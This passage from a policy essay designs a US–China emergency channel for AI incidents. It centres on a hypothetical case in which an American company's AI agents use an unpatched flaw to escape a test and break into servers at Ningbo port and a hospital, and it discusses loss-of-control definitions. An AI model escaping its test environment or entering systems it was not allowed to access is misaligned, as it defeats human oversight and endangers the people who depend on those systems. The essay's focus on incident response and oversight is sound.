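The notice leaves out the model's name and abilities, the contents of the test and anything that American intelligence knows about the port. It also leaves out an unpatched security flaw that the agents used to get out of the test. Describing the flaw would help Chinese technicians look for it elsewhere, but it could also help Chinese hackers attack American systems. The company reports the flaw to the software's maker, as OpenAI did in July, and the State Department can share it once a patch is available. If the port's servers had the same flaw, the Americans could suggest a way to block it without explaining how to exploit it.

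At 03:31 the Chinese duty officer confirms that US-014 has arrived and that its signature is valid. Confirming this commits her government to nothing, so she doesn't need permission. Technicians in Ningbo find the three logins. At 04:40 she replies that the servers are offline and that a fourth, at a hospital, contains the same programs. She asks what the programs do and whether any part of the American government knew about the operation.

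The American officer passes the technical question to the company and answers it within half an hour. He marks the other question "referred" and gives it to the senior official, who raises it with a counterpart in Beijing on a separate political line.

At 05:00 another message, numbered US-015, reaches the Chinese ministry by ordinary email. It appears to come from the American duty officer and says the servers are clean and can go back online. It has no signature. The Chinese officer treats it as unconfirmed and leaves the servers off.

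The right number worries her because it suggests that the email's author has seen the earlier traffic, so she stops trusting the dedicated link too. She contacts the Chinese embassy in Washington over the embassy's own network, and a diplomat there drives to the State Department with a sealed list of questions and answers. The American officer gives the correct answer and says he did not send the email. Both sides switch to spare terminals with unused keys and compare every message since the start, in case someone has altered one.

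By 07:00, less than five hours after the first alert, they are working normally again. They rejected the false message without knowing whether it came from a program left by the agents, a criminal or a government, and they still don't know.

### Thresholds and false alarms

The case for such a channel depends on the two governments having agreed what to report. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that a definition that is too narrow misses real threats, while one that is too wide gives staff more work than they can handle. A complicated definition also causes delays, because people have to work out whether it applies.

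*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", its argument that a system does not threaten national security. This definition would work between a company and its own government, because both can read the argument, but Beijing would not have read it. The test that Washington's June 2026 executive order uses to decide which models need special review would not work either, because it is classified. Two rival governments need a trigger that both can observe, such as AI agents from one country entering computers in the other without permission.

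The number of false alarms depends mostly on how rare the real events are. Suppose monitoring at American companies flags 200 events a month, and only one is a real break-in in China. An engineer makes a quick check that catches 95% of real break-ins but also passes 5% of the harmless events:

- Real notices: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a month
- False notices: 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 a month

Only about one notice in 11 would be real. If another hour of checking cut the share of harmless events that trigger a notice from 5% to 0.5%, about half the notices would be real. But an agent as fast as the one at Hugging Face would take about 150 more actions in that hour.

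These figures are invented, but any single threshold forces this choice between speed and accuracy. The governments could instead use two grades of notice. A company's quick check would be enough to justify a request to review logs, which a technician could handle later if the addresses belong to an unimportant system. A request to disconnect servers immediately would require a confirmed intrusion into a vital system. Regular lower-grade notices would also give the staff practice.

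### Who has to be ready

The duty officer in the case acted quickly because the company phoned him. American rules on such reporting are confused. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that it did not say how it would enforce this. The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published their advice, which includes notifying the government among ten practices they call voluntary. By November the White House was urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents (Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). Limiting liability makes sense because engineers will be slower to phone the government if lawyers have to approve the call.

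The 2025 incident proposal would require notice immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovery. In the Ningbo case, a company that took the full 24 hours would have reported in the early hours of Sunday, long after the port noticed its cranes malfunctioning. A one-hour deadline for reporting a confirmed entry into a system abroad would be demanding but possible, if the company could send an incomplete report and correct it later.

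A deadline does not help if the company hasn't noticed anything, so **the channel also has to carry questions**. Hugging Face knew about its intruder before OpenAI did. A Chinese victim in the same position should be able to send its evidence and ask whether an American company recognises it. The State Department could then send the addresses and times to every large developer at once and ask each to search its logs. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise companies to set up their own lines for outside reports.

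The duty officer at each end needs authority to confirm receipt, send a standard notice and ask technicians to check something. Anything that assigns blame or makes a promise should go to someone more senior. The technicians need authority to disconnect a server, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

The channel should be out-of-band, meaning separate from both the AI companies' systems and the ministries' normal networks. In the case, the forger may have learned the message number from an official's notes in ordinary email. Staff should therefore keep such notes on the channel's own equipment, though this is inconvenient and easy to forget late at night.

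### A small shared vocabulary

Words that seem clear can be misread. "Contained" could mean that an intruder has stopped spreading or that it is gone, and a port manager who assumes it is gone may reconnect too early. The notice about Ningbo avoids the word and says separately that the agents have stopped and that their programs may still be running.

The governments have some definitions to build on. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one whose source is an AI system, and a cyber incident as one whose target is a computer system or its data. The break-in at Ningbo was both, so reports of it could go to two different offices in each capital unless the governments agree on which one leads. The agencies also define a near miss but leave a severity scale for future work. In 2025, China's standards committee published a framework that grades AI risks, so the Americans could start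 by comparing their own drafts with it.

Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, suggests organising the talks around the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. An emergency channel could leave out most systemic risks, such as job losses, because they do not need an immediate response. It needs a term for the worst malfunctions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. That description is useful for planning, but a duty officer would need something easier to check, such as whether the company has tried and failed to switch the system off.

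### Other countries

The agents in the case reached China through Singapore, where technicians could have cut the connection before anyone in Beijing had read the notice. A channel between two countries therefore also needs a phone number for any third country that the connection passes through. The UN directory of cyber contacts may be able to supply it.

The planned US–China channel is for incidents involving each country's own models. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it against an American bank, it is unclear who would have to send the warning. The Chinese company that made the model could neither see the attack nor stop it. The best rule would be that whoever has the facts sends them, regardless of who made the model. Elmgren and Koh would start with two countries, because that makes agreement easier, and leave room for more to join later.

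### Rehearsing it

American and Chinese officials do not appear to have practised responding to an AI incident of this kind in any public exercise. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play in which an organisation deals with a fictional AI system that fails in a dangerous setting (In-Q-Tel, 2026). Managers can learn from it that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the system off. The role-play does not include a foreign government that suspects the failure was deliberate.

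CATALINK's Geneva exercise comes closer on that point, but its fictional crisis began with damaged undersea cables, not AI. A joint drill could combine the two. The governments could invent an incident, start the exercise on a weekend without warning the duty staff, and put one forged message among the real ones. They should include a company's engineers, because officials who play the company will answer their own questions too easily.

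### Lies, secrets and silence

A government could use the channel to pass off a failed attack as a runaway test. The channel cannot prevent this, but the victim could still check and use the addresses it receives without believing the explanation. False requests are a greater danger. If a notice could persuade China to shut down a port, an enemy could close the port without hacking its cranes. The notice about Ningbo therefore tells the recipient what to look for in its own logs before it disconnects anything. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend far more of their systems than necessary if they cannot see how far an AI incident has spread. Providing exact addresses also reduces the risk of such unnecessary shutdowns.

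Even a careful notice reveals something about the sender's capabilities. After US-014, Beijing would know that an American model can break into this kind of software. It would have learned much of that from its own logs, but the notice would let it know sooner and with certainty. American companies have the most capable models, so Washington would probably send more of the early notices and reveal more than it learned. Elmgren and Koh want a channel that gives neither side an advantage, which may not be possible. The exchange can still be worthwhile for the Americans if it prevents China from retaliating for an accident.

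China's record of ignoring calls is the hardest objection to answer. Ruhl acknowledges this record and sees it as a reason to build a habit of using hotlines. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies partly because they expect military ones to be more vulnerable to political quarrels. They also see signs that both governments now fear the same things. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and American models that find software flaws have worried officials in both countries.

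Another reason to expect Beijing to answer a warning about Ningbo is that the warning could help save a Chinese port. Beijing may find it much harder to send a warning of its own. A Chinese duty officer would have to tell a foreign rival about a Chinese company's failure, perhaps before the party leadership had discussed it. The two governments should therefore agree that a first notice admits no fault, and practise sending such notices in both directions.

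If nobody in Beijing confirms receipt within 15 minutes, the American officer should try other contacts instead of calling the same number again. He can call the embassy and send the server addresses to China's national computer emergency team, whose technicians could disconnect the servers while the ministry decides whether to reply.
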